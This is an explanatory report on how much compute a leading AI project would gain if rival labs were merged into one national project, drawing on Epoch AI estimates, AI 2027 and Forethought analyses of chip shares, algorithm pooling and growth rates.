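# Merging rival AI labs into one national project: how large a one-time gain in compute?

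## What would it mean to merge rival AI labs into one national project?

Merging rival AI labs into one national project means combining the developers of the most advanced AI systems into a single effort that a government directs or sponsors. In the United States, the candidates would include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each trains its own models on chips it owns or rents, and keeps its best methods from the others. A merged project would have most of those chips, and perhaps the labs' people and methods as well. No government has yet done this. Forecasters of AI progress are interested in the idea because the largest single project could grow several times over without waiting for factories to make more chips.

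### Where the idea came from

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says people in Silicon Valley had talked for years about a Manhattan Project for AI, modelled on the US programme that built the atomic bomb, before Leopold Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wide audience in June 2024. In *The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the US government would have some form of project to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, meaning AI at least as good as people at every kind of mental work). He expected the leading labs to merge "voluntarily" (his quotation marks). His reasons were mostly about security and command. He thought a start-up could not keep Chinese spies out, and that no chief executive should have sole charge of something as militarily important as nuclear weapons. He mentions pooled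 computing power only in passing, in a line about using every available GPU, the type of chip that does most AI work.

Five months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024). All twelve members voted for the report. The specific measures are multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating, which puts a programme's orders ahead of other customers' at its suppliers. They do not include merging labs, although the program's name suggests a single project.

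*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (December 2024), by Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, examines such a merger. They concluded, very tentatively, that it would probably do net harm by concentrating power. Pooled compute would speed the project up, while bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas would slow it down, and they did not know which effect was larger.

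In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which China merges its AI developers and American officials draw up a plan for something similar. Three months later, Epoch AI, an institute that tracks trends in AI, published *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025). In a footnote, Berg and Ho estimated, without giving a derivation, that consolidation alone would give the largest project four to five times as much compute.

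### Compute, and what labs do with it

Compute is the computing capacity of AI chips. Since chips differ in performance, analysts convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent, which is the processing performance of one Nvidia H100 chip. A chip twice as fast counts as two H100-equivalents.

Labs use compute to train models and to run them. During training, chips process huge amounts of text and other data and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs improve. Inference is running a trained model, for paying customers or for the lab's own work. Labs also run many experiments, mostly small training runs that test an idea before the lab tries it in a large one. The fictional leading company in *AI 2027* uses a quarter of its compute for experiments in mid-2027, and another 6% to run copies of its own AI that write the code for those experiments.

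Suppose a lab has one million H100-equivalents. It uses 400,000 to serve customers, 300,000 for experiments and 300,000 to train its next model. An H100 can do roughly 10^15 arithmetic operations a second in a number format common in training. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another, so take 40% of that figure, and let the run last 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds. (Both assumptions are ones that Berg and Ho use.) The run then comes to

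$$300{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4 \times 8.64\ \text{million} \approx 10^{27}\ \text{operations},$$

about fifty times their figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's model of 2023.

Effective compute is this physical quantity multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If researchers find a training method that reaches the same result with half the operations, the lab's effective compute doubles without any new chips, and 10^27 operations now do what 2 × 10^27 did before. Kokotajlo and colleagues attributed about half of AI progress, as of early 2025, to better algorithms and the rest to more compute.

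### What there is to pool

A merged project would have the sum of the labs' chips. Two data centres with half a million H100-equivalents each would give it a million. The chips can stay where they are, and the merger changes only who decides which jobs they run.

Researchers are harder to pool than compute, partly because they can resign. Aschenbrenner pictured a core team of a few hundred moving to a secure site. That would be a small part of the staff of several large companies, and the plan assumes that the right people would agree to go.

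Algorithms and weights are information, so a second user can copy them with almost no effort while the first keeps them. But they overlap between labs, and two labs that have found the same trick gain nothing by sharing it. There is also no known way to add together the weights of two separately trained models to get one model twice as good. A merged project would more likely keep the best model and take ideas from the others. Data can also be copied, and they overlap too. The labs have trained on much the same public text, so the new material would be what each holds privately, such as records of how customers use its products or demonstrations that it paid experts to produce.

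The merged project has all of its members' chips, but its knowledge is less than the sum of theirs, so any estimate has to treat chips and knowledge separately.

### The forms a merger could take

In a note to the forum version of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, Hadshar and Davidson define centralising as either merging all existing AGI projects or shutting down all but the leader. Government involvement could range up to outright nationalisation, though they think the milder end of that range is more likely. A merger would pool the projects' compute, but shutting rivals down would not do so by itself, since the owners of the idle chips could rent them to anyone. The leader would gain compute only if it received those chips.

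In *AI 2027*, the American contingency plan is for the White House to take the trailing companies' data centres and give them to the leading company. The plan does not include the trailing companies' researchers, methods or data, although researchers who have lost their chips might well move to the leading company too.

A shared project for training is a more limited arrangement. In the discussion below Hadshar and Davidson's essay, one of the two explained that by "centralised" they meant only that a single project does the pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns general knowledge and skills from a very large amount of data. They suggest a version that would be allowed to do only pre-training and safety testing. It would have to share access to models close to its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and compete to sell them. Such a project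 would need the chips, methods and specialists used in pre-training. The companies would keep their product staff, their customer data and the chips that serve their customers.

Aschenbrenner expected a consortium, a joint venture between the cloud providers, the labs and the government, with a relationship to the Pentagon like that of Boeing or Lockheed Martin. What it pooled would depend on the contracts. Some labs rent much of their compute, so merging them without the cloud providers would pool their rental contracts rather than the chips themselves. A consortium could also have countries as members. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) considers that option, and Aschenbrenner wanted to bring in Britain, Japan and South Korea under an agreement modeled on the secret wartime one in which Churchill and Roosevelt pooled their countries' work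 on the atomic bomb.

The most extreme option is full nationalisation, in which the state takes ownership of private assets. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) starts from a scenario close to this, in which the US government directly controls AGI development.

| Form | Chips | Researchers | Algorithms and weights | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals' data centres go to the leader | Yes | No | No | No |
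| Shared project for training | Those needed for pre-training | Pre-training specialists | Those for pre-training | Training data, not customer data |
| Consortium | By contract | Probably a core team | By contract | By contract |
| Full nationalisation | All that the labs own; rented chips need a further step | Those who stay | Yes | Yes |

A merger can also change form over time. The Chinese merger in *AI 2027* begins as a channel for sharing information between companies. Over about a year, it grows into a collective that shares researchers, algorithmic insights, datasets and compute.

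A government can control AI labs without pooling their resources, but the word "nationalisation" blurs this distinction. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says the term can obscure as much as it clarifies. *Soft Nationalization* argues that consolidation into one project is unlikely for legal, political and practical reasons, and that Washington will instead gain influence over separate labs through a growing set of policy levers. That would give the government a great deal of control without any pooling. In 2026, senior US officials reportedly discussed taking equity stakes in AI companies, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Such stakes would also give the government some control without moving any chips from one lab to another.

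### The accounting

The leading project's gain from a merger comes down to one line:

$$\text{gain in effective compute} = \frac{\text{pooled compute} \times \text{usable fraction}}{\text{leading lab's compute}} \times \text{gain from pooled algorithms}$$

The compute multiplier is the pooled compute divided by the leading lab's compute just before the merger. The usable fraction is the share of the pool that the project can use for AI development after meeting any customer obligations it inherits and writing off chips it cannot use. The last term is the leader's efficiency gain from its former rivals' methods.

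In an invented example, the leading lab has one million H100-equivalents and its rivals have two million between them, so the multiplier is 3. If the project can use half of the pool for development, and the rivals' methods make its algorithms 20% more efficient, the gain falls to 3 × 0.5 × 1.2, or 1.8.

The formula can also mislead if the leader's chips are counted by different rules before and after the merger. In this example, the leader was already using 400,000 of its chips to serve customers, which left 600,000 for development. The project's 1.5 million usable chips are 2.5 times that number, so the gain is 2.5 × 1.2, or 3. The figure of 1.8 compares the project's development chips with all of the leader's chips, including those serving customers, so it treats serving customers as a loss caused by the merger. For the pace of research, 3 is the better guide.

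A merger raises the leader's compute only once, however large the gain. After that, the combined pool grows only as fast as the supply of new chips allows.

### The leader's gain and the national total

Merging the labs does not immediately change the number of chips in the country. In the example, the country still has three million H100-equivalents, but the leading project's share rises from a third to all of them. Similarly, the plan in *AI 2027* would raise the leading company's share of the world's compute from 20% to 50%, while American companies' combined share stays at 70%. Adding a merger gain to a forecast that already treats all of a country's compute as available to one project would count the same chips twice.

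The nation as a whole can gain only by using the same chips better. One way is to eliminate duplicated work. Rival labs each train a flagship model, and each repeats experiments that have already failed elsewhere, because companies seldom tell competitors what did not work. If four labs would each have given 50,000 chips to the same experiment, one project can run it once and free 150,000 chips. A merged project can also spread the best algorithms. When a trailing lab's chips run the leader's more efficient method, the country's effective compute rises without adding chips, and the trailing lab's staff need not spend a year finding the method themselves.

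The other source of gain is that a single training run can be larger. Before the merger, no run in the example could use more than one million chips, even if the leader dropped everything else. After it, a run could use three million. How much that matters depends on whether one very large run achieves something that several smaller ones cannot.

Duplicated work can still be useful. Four teams working on a problem separately may try four different solutions, while a single management may back the wrong one. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge that several projects could be more efficient than one if competition produces enough extra innovation to make up for the repeated work. A merger could therefore make the leader much larger while the national gain is far smaller than the leader's, or even negative.

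The leader's gain still matters because a country's lead over a foreign rival depends largely on how advanced its best project is. Hadshar and Davidson suggest that a faster American project might even reduce the pressure to race, since a longer lead would leave more time to slow down later, when the systems become dangerous.

### Merging is not spending

Proposals for an AI Manhattan Project usually combine the merger with a very large budget. Berg and Ho separate the project into three parts: a government starts it, private AI resources come under it, and investment reaches the share of national income that the Manhattan Project or the Apollo moon programme took at its peak. That share would be 0.4% or 0.8% of US GDP, about $122 billion or $244 billion a year in today's economy. Only the investment buys new chips, which take time to make and need power stations to run them. Aschenbrenner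 also combines the merger with new spending, with Congress voting trillions for chips and power. The Commission asked for the funding without the merger.

Berg and Ho found that the full programme could bring training runs about two years ahead of schedule by the end of 2027, against about one year for consolidation alone. Most of the second year seems to come from concentrating chips that American companies would have bought anyway, rather than from extra spending. The Apollo-sized budget of $244 billion a year is close to the $230 billion a year that they project for US spending on AI hardware if existing trends continue. Their one-year figure also assumes that the project gives its largest training run the same share of its chips as labs do now, whereas the two-year figure assumes that the whole national stock is used for a single run for 100 days.

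## How much more compute would the leading project have?

If the five American labs with the most compute had pooled it at the end of 2025, the merged project would have had about 3.5 times as much as the largest of them, OpenAI. OpenAI's compute was growing about fourfold a year, so it would have needed roughly eleven months to reach that amount alone. The multiple ranges from under 3 to about 7, depending on the date and which chips are counted.

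To turn a compute multiplier *m* into time, suppose that the leader's compute grows by a factor *g* each year. Without a merger, the leader would reach the merged project's compute after *t* years, where g^t = m, so

$$t = \frac{\ln m}{\ln g}$$

If compute grows fourfold a year, a multiplier of 4 equals one year of compute growth and a multiplier of 2 equals six months. If compute grows only 2.25-fold a year, a multiplier of 4 equals 1.7 years of growth. AI research would not necessarily speed up by the same amount.

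### What lies behind Epoch's one year and two years

Berg and Ho equated their four- to fivefold gain from consolidation with about a year of growth in training runs. They start from a trend of fourfold growth a year, and at that rate the formula gives 1.0 to 1.2 years.

Their larger headline figure is a training run of 2 × 10^29 operations by the end of 2027, two years ahead of the trend. That is 10,000 times the size of GPT-4's run and about 500 times that of xAI's Grok 3, the largest they knew of when they wrote. Two years of fourfold annual growth make a factor of 16. Consolidation accounts for a factor of about 4.5, which leaves a factor of about 3.6 to explain.

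Nearly all of the factor of 3.6 comes from using the whole stock of chips for one run. Berg and Ho's figures imply that, if trends continue, the leading lab's biggest run in late 2027 would use a little over a quarter of its chips for 100 days. Any lab could use all of its own chips for one run without merging, if it were willing to stop its experiments and give up customer revenue. So only the factor of 4.5 comes from the merger.

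Berg and Ho also mention an obstacle that applies mostly to the single giant run. Before scaling up a thousandfold, a lab normally does a series of smaller runs to find out what breaks, and these take months however many chips it has. Berg and Ho suggest this is partly why OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. They were less worried about electricity. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, and American utilities already planned to add 8.8 gigawatts of gas-fired capacity in 2027.

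Berg and Ho calculated the size of the run in two ways. The first assumes an Apollo-sized budget, with the government spending $244 billion a year for three years, a fifth of it on things other than hardware, and each dollar buying 30% more computing power every year. Running those chips for 100 days at 40% of their rated speed, in 8-bit arithmetic, gives 1.2 × 10^29 operations. The second assumes no government spending and extrapolates Nvidia's sales to American companies. That came to about $230 billion a year on top of $99 billion of hardware already in place, or 27 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027. Berg and Ho estimated that those chips would perform around 3 × 10^29 operations in 100 days. At the same 40% of rated speed, the total would be 1.9 × 10^29, close to the headline figure. Both totals exceed the Apollo-budget estimate, even though they exclude Google's TPU chips,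 which made up about a quarter of AI computing capacity in mid-2024.

Public money would add compute if it came on top of private spending and chipmakers could fill the extra orders. Doubling the stock of chips would equal about six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate. But private spending has risen a great deal since Berg and Ho wrote. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), capital spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year worldwide, equal to about 3% of US GDP, compared with 0.8% for the Apollo programme at its peak. The trillion includes buildings and other countries' purchases, so it is not directly comparable with the $230 billion, but a budget matching the Manhattan Project's as a share of GDP, $122 billion a year, would be a modest addition to it.

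### Working out the multiplier from shares of world compute

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, gave enough detail to calculate a multiplier step by step. He estimated what share of the world's AI chips each developer used at the end of 2024, and forecast the shares for the end of 2027. Google and Meta use many of their chips to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so he also estimated how much of each company's share went to work on AGI. He put this at around 30% of their chips in 2024, and forecast that it would rise to 90% at Google and 80% at Meta by 2027.

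| Share of world compute used | End of 2024 | End of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 5% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 4% | 11% |
| xAI | 2% | 12% |
| Google, AGI work | 6% | 16% |
| Meta, AGI work | 4% | 6% |
| Five labs together | 21% | 65% |
| Together ÷ OpenAI | 4.2 | 3.25 |

Dean puts growth in the world's stock of chips at 2.25-fold a year and growth in the leader's share of it at about 1.5-fold a year, so the leader's own stock grows 3.4-fold a year. At that rate, the multiplier of 4.2 equals 1.2 years of growth, and the multiplier of 3.25 equals just under one year.

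Two of the entries are questionable. Dean treats OpenAI as the leader in 2027 for illustration, but by his own figures Google's AGI effort was slightly larger at the end of 2024. With Google as the leader, the first multiplier drops from 4.2 to 3.5. He also says xAI uses only chips it owns, yet his figures for 2027 have it owning 9% of the world's chips and using 12%. If 9% is right, the second multiplier is 3.1.

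The multiplier shrinks between the two dates because OpenAI's share quadruples while the five labs' combined share only triples. It also depends much less on how many chips the government takes. At the end of 2024, American companies used 68% of the world's AI chips. Pooling all of them would have given the project 13.6 times OpenAI's compute, against 4.2 times for the AGI labs alone. By the end of 2027, Dean expects the labs to have taken over most of those chips, so adding every other American user raises the multiplier only from 3.25 to 3.8, which is worth 1.1 years and is the maximum without foreign chips. If the leader's share rose to 40%, a merger could not double its compute.

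The contingency plan in *AI 2027* raises the leading company's share of world compute from 20% to 50%. This multiplies its compute by only 2.5, a gain worth nine months.

The gain would shrink over time if the leader would otherwise have kept outgrowing everyone else. A merged project has no domestic rivals left to take share from, so its compute can grow only about as fast as the world's stock, which is 2.25-fold a year on Dean's numbers. The unmerged leader's compute would have kept growing 3.4-fold a year. The merged project would start with 3.25 times the compute that the leader would otherwise have had, but the ratio would fall to 2.2 after one year and 1.4 after two. If the leader could have kept up that pace, it would have reached the same 65% of world compute in a little under three years by buying and renting chips on the market.

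### What the labs were using at the end of 2025

Since Dean wrote in April 2025, Epoch AI has estimated how much compute the same five labs were actually using for research, training and inference combined. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives the figures for the end of 2025, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives those for the end of 2024. SpaceXAI is the new name of xAI, which SpaceX has bought.

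| H100-equivalents used | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% range, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million |
| Together | 1,464,000 | 6,127,000 | |
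| Together ÷ largest | 3.5 | 3.5 | |

The multiplier did not change during 2025, because the labs' combined compute grew about as fast as the leader's, a little over fourfold. At fourfold growth a year, the leader would take about eleven months to get the same 3.5-fold increase without a merger.

Merging five labs multiplies the largest one's compute by at most five, and by exactly five only if they are all the same size. Berg and Ho's figure of four to five therefore requires either five labs of nearly equal size or chips from outside the five. On Epoch's central estimates, the labs were too unequal for a gain that large, since OpenAI alone had 28% of the total.

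The estimate for OpenAI is much firmer than those for DeepMind and Anthropic. OpenAI has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centres it uses, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this to H100-equivalents using the mix of chips that Nvidia was selling at the time. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bills gave 1.64 million, close to the 1.74 million in the table. For DeepMind, Epoch started with the roughly 5 million H100-equivalents that Google owned, then assumed that 69% were running and that DeepMind used 46% of those. Google has disclosed only that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, which runs DeepMind's models and also serves outside customers. For Anthropic, Epoch relied on a memo to investors in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity.

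Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) explains that the ranges come from simulations that repeatedly draw a value for each uncertain input. If DeepMind were at the top of its range and the others at their central values, DeepMind would lead and the multiplier would be 2.8. If Anthropic and Meta were both at the top of theirs, it would be 4.2. Converted to time, the two cases are only about nine months and just over twelve months, because the conversion takes a logarithm. Whether to count the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own cloud customers matters about as much. Epoch left them out, but they could add up to 25% to OpenAI's total, and including them lowers the multiplier to 3.0.

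The lab with the most chips may also not lead in effective compute. At the end of 2025 OpenAI had 1.5 times as many H100-equivalents as Anthropic, so Anthropic would have led if its algorithms had been more than 1.5 times as efficient as OpenAI's. A merger built around Anthropic would have multiplied its chips by 5.1. Nobody outside the labs can check how their algorithms compare, and the two companies' compute has been converging.

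In the Dwarkesh Podcast's *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, Dylan Patel, founder of the research firm SemiAnalysis, forecast that Anthropic and OpenAI would both have more than 5 gigawatts by the end of 2026. Part of Anthropic's growth comes from a competitor, SpaceX. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Deals like this change which lab has the most compute without changing the total that a merger would combine.

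For a rough projection to the end of 2026, suppose that OpenAI's compute quadruples again to about 7 million H100-equivalents, that Google's and Meta's labs triple theirs as the world's stock triples, and that SpaceXAI keeps about 1.5 million for itself. The multiplier is then 3.0 if Anthropic's compute also quadruples, and 3.3 if it matches OpenAI's.

In later years, the answer depends on whether the two leaders' share of compute keeps growing. Patel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to take 40% to 50% of the compute added worldwide in 2027, up from about 30% in 2026, and to control most of the world's usable compute by late 2028. Suppose they then split 60% of it equally and other American users have another 15%. Pooling all the American compute would give the project 2.5 times as much as either lab had alone, and merging only the two labs would give it twice as much. Patel himself had doubts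 about this pace, because the labs would have to outbid everyone else at much higher prices and might not earn enough to do so if safety concerns or regulation kept their best models off the market.

Epoch AI made a more cautious calculation along the same lines. If the two companies together began with 20% of the world's compute and their compute grew a third faster than the total, they would double their share in two and a half years and have around 80% within five. A merger late in that process would add much less than one today, because the two companies would already hold most of the world's compute.

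### Owners, users and developers

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, so a list of chip owners differs from a list of labs. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI also found that the five American "hyperscalers" (companies with the largest fleets of data centres), Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle, together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. The government would therefore now need the cooperation of five companies to reach most of the world's AI chips.

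If the government gave the hyperscalers' chips to OpenAI, OpenAI would have 4.9 to 6.5 times as much compute. This assumes that the hyperscalers had 71% of the 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents that Epoch estimated were running worldwide at the end of 2025, which would take OpenAI from 1.7 million to between 8.5 and 11.4 million. Using the roughly 20 million sold by then would raise the multiplier to 8, but would count uninstalled chips for the hyperscalers and only running ones for OpenAI. Dividing 71% by Google's 25% gives a multiplier of 2.8, which is less useful for judging AI development because no lab has the use of all Google's chips. DeepMind had less than a third of them on Epoch's central estimate, partly because some of the others had not yet been installed.

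The whole sum has to count chips either by owner or by user. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* assigns rented chips to the cloud company, while Epoch's estimates of use assign them to the lab. A TPU that Google rents to Anthropic is therefore in both Google's 5 million and Anthropic's 1.2 million, and adding those figures counts it twice. These arrangements are getting more complicated, as Google itself has agreed to rent about 280,000 H100-equivalents from SpaceX starting in October 2026.

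The best comparison for research speed would leave out the chips that serve customers, but the data are limited. OpenAI used about half of its compute, roughly 900,000 H100-equivalents, for research and training in 2025. Epoch AI found weak evidence that DeepMind used around a million for research and training. Anthropic spent more than half of its compute budget on them. If Meta and SpaceXAI also used half, the five labs together used about 3.3 million H100-equivalents for development, 3.3 times as many as DeepMind. This is close to the ratio of 3.5 for all of the labs' chips, which suggests that counting all chips is a fair shortcut.

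| Pool at the end of 2025 | Compared with | Multiplier | Years at fourfold growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| All compute the five labs use | All compute OpenAI uses | 3.5 | 0.9 |
| The five labs' development compute | DeepMind's development compute | About 3.3 | 0.9 |
| All chips the hyperscalers own | All chips Google owns | 2.8 | 0.8 |
| The hyperscalers' running chips | All compute OpenAI uses | 4.9–6.5 | 1.1–1.4 |
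| All compute the five labs use | OpenAI's development compute | 7 | 1.4 |

The 7 in the last row is for a project that stops serving customers altogether. The merger accounts for a factor of 3.5, and cutting off customers accounts for the remaining factor of 2, which OpenAI could have gained without merging.

### China's merger

Dean forecast that AGI work in China would grow from 2% or 3% of world compute at the end of 2024 to 12% at the end of 2027. This four- to sixfold rise comes entirely from reallocating chips from other users to AGI work. China's total share of world compute hardly changes, going from 14% to 13%, while the fraction of China's compute used for AGI work rises to 90%. *AI 2027* has China merging its developers in the same period, but this reallocation could happen without a merger.

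Unification is a separate gain, and its size depends on how Chinese developers divide the compute before they merge. Dean gives one figure for all AGI development in China, and Epoch puts all Chinese owners in a single category, so neither shows this split. If four developers had equal amounts, combining them would multiply the leader's compute by 4. If one of them already had half, the multiplier would be 2. If four equal developers together had 3% of world compute, each would have 0.75%. Unification would raise the leading project's share to 3%, and reallocation would raise it to 12%, a 16-fold increase in total.

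The reallocation factor is uncertain because Dean's starting figures are inconsistent. In one passage, he says China devoted 20% of its compute to AGI work in late 2024, which would be about 3% of world compute, given China's 14% share. In another, he gives the starting share as 2% of world compute but says AGI work was taking 40% of China's total, which would be 5.6%. His end point is consistent, since 90% of 13% is about 12%. Reallocation therefore multiplies compute by about 4, 6 or 2, depending on whether the starting share was 3%, 2% or 5.6%.

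China owns much less compute than Dean's shares suggest. Epoch AI estimated that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world total at the end of 2025, and that this share had been falling. Chip Briefing's *Visualising the AI buildout + Personal News* gives their total as about 1.16 million H100-equivalents, up from 244,000 at the start of 2024. Chinese companies together therefore owned about as much compute as Anthropic used, and a third less than OpenAI used. If a national project had taken 90% of it for AGI work, as Dean expects by 2027, OpenAI alone would have had 1.7 times as much compute as the project, and the five American labs together nearly six times as much.

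Epoch's figure leaves out smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Dean tried to include both by counting half of the chips owned in the rest of the world as China's. Smuggling probably does not close the gap. Epoch cites one estimate that more than 100,000 Nvidia chips were smuggled in 2024, and reports for 2025 point to at least tens of thousands more. Rented compute is harder to judge because neither source measures it directly.

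China could still gain more time than the United States from the same multiplier, because its stock of chips is growing more slowly. The rise from 244,000 to 1.16 million in two years is about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, a unification multiplier of 4 equals 1.8 years of growth, compared with one year for an American lab growing fourfold a year. This assumes that the leading Chinese developer would otherwise have grown only as fast as the national stock. If Chinese developers were already taking chips from other uses, as in Dean's forecast, their compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year and the same merger would equal 1.1 years of growth.

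## What would pooling algorithms and researchers add?

Pooling the labs' private methods would probably add much less than pooling their chips. It would make the leader's algorithms an estimated 1.3 to 1.5 times as efficient. At fourfold growth a year, that equals two to three and a half months of growth, compared with eleven months for the 3.5-fold gain in chips. The estimate is rough because nobody outside the labs has measured how much their private methods overlap. The value of pooling researchers is even harder to estimate, but research depends less on people as AI systems take over more of it.

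### Why differences matter more than distance

Effective compute is chips times algorithmic efficiency. If a rival's training method let each chip do 1.2 times as much, a 3.5-fold gain in chips would become a 4.2-fold gain in effective compute.

Take two equally efficient labs. Besides what the whole field knows, each has four private improvements, and each improvement cuts the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 1.2. If the two labs have no improvement in common, the merged project has eight of them and is more efficient than either lab was by a factor of

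$$1.2^4 \approx 2.1.$$

If both labs have the same four, the project gains nothing. If they have two in common, it gains a factor of 1.2², or 1.44. The labs are level in all three cases, so knowing this does not help predict the gain.

The size of the efficiency gap between two labs does not reveal how much they would gain by pooling algorithms either. A rival whose only improvements are two of the leader's four is 1.44 times less efficient than the leader and would add nothing. An equally inefficient rival might have two improvements that the leader lacks, which would make the leader 1.44 times more efficient.

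Pooling published methods would add nothing, because the leading lab already has them, and they include some of the largest advances on record. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that language-model training became about 3,360 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Two published changes accounted for 88% of this gain on a logarithmic scale. The first was the switch from an older type of network, the LSTM, to the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, and the second was a better rule for dividing compute between larger models and more data.

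### Improvements that do not combine freely

The example assumes that the eight improvements work as well together as they do separately. In practice, many depend on a particular architecture, scale or data pipeline. Adam, a standard method for adjusting a model's weights during training, helps Transformers, but most of the best LSTMs used other methods.

Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small Transformers. They replaced modern components with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more compute each version needed to reach the same score. Multiplying the separate effects of four components gave a predicted 3.55-fold gain, but replacing all four at once showed a gain of only 1.33-fold. For all the changes they tested, including the switch from LSTMs, the product was 21.7-fold and the measured gain was 7.9-fold.

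Measured in doublings, a factor of 7.9 is about two-thirds of the predicted gain, while a factor of 1.33 is less than a quarter of it. The second fraction is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs instead of fitted trends gives a factor of 2.7. If two-thirds is typical, the two labs with nothing in common would gain a factor of 1.6 from pooling, rather than 2.1.

Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would run worse than the original Model T because the engine doesn't fit the other parts, so the test would exaggerate how much engines have improved. In the same way, a lab that measures a private method's benefit by removing it from its own model will probably overestimate how much a rival would gain by adopting it. These experiments used models with at most 29 million weights, tiny by current standards, so the exact ratios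 may not hold for frontier models.

A merger can also make some algorithms more useful by increasing scale. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with scale, from about 8-fold to 29-fold within the range of the experiments. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many other past improvements also helped more at larger scale. A project with 3.5 times the chips would get more from such methods, including those it already had.

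### What outsiders can infer about overlap

The labs are close in capability. Epoch AI found that 17 models took the top spot on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into one score, between February 2024 and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The lead changes hands between labs less often than this suggests, because three of the six longest leads since March 2023 ended when one OpenAI model passed another, as GPT-5 Pro did GPT-5. Some of the changes also fall within the margin of error. In June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro was 0.3 points ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rises 14 points a year, so that lead was about a week of progress.

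A model's score depends on its training compute as well as the lab's methods. To separate the two, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They estimated how much of the variation in scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of language models, came from training compute, from progress shared by all developers, and from the company that built the model. Company effects explained 14% to 18% of the variation. At the frontier, compute accounted for 80% to 90% of performance, which supports the view that combining the labs' chips would matter more than sharing their secret methods.

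The results from Mertens and colleagues also imply an efficiency factor for each company. Across the full sample, xAI's factor is about twice Google's, with OpenAI and Anthropic in between. Among the larger models alone, the gap between xAI and Google grows to more than sixfold. The data are too poor to rank the companies, because one standard error on OpenAI's factor is more than sevenfold and the compute figures for large closed models are outsiders' estimates. The analysis also leaves out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Even precise factors would measure only each company's efficiency, and two equally efficient companies can have the same methods or entirely different ones.

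Another approach is to ask how much a lab can discover before its rivals catch up. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability fell about sixfold a year, with a range from no improvement to 50-fold. The range is so wide because the calculation depends on how much a model's capability rises with extra compute when the algorithms stay the same. The data allowed an estimate of this for only three families of Meta's Llama models, and the three estimates differed. *GATE* (2025), a model of the economics of AI automation, cites earlier work in which the compute needed by language models halved every eight months, or fell 2.8-fold a year.

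Nobody has measured how long a method stays private, but the gaps between leading models and their followers give a rough idea. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, have trailed closed ones by four months on average, according to Epoch AI. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, as Epoch AI found in a separate comparison. These gaps also reflect differences in compute, and a follower can catch up by finding methods of its own. If a lab keeps its discoveries to itself for four or seven months, its private improvements add up to:

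| Yearly gain in efficiency | Private for 4 months | Private for 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2.8-fold | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 6-fold | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| 50-fold | 3.7 | 9.8 |

For any given rate and delay, these figures are upper limits, because the yearly rates include methods that labs published or that several found at once. The rates are also uncertain. Epoch AI warned that different assumptions could change some estimates of software progress by nearly a factor of ten, and that most of the progress might come from better data rather than new algorithms. If so, private datasets would be the most useful thing for the labs to share.

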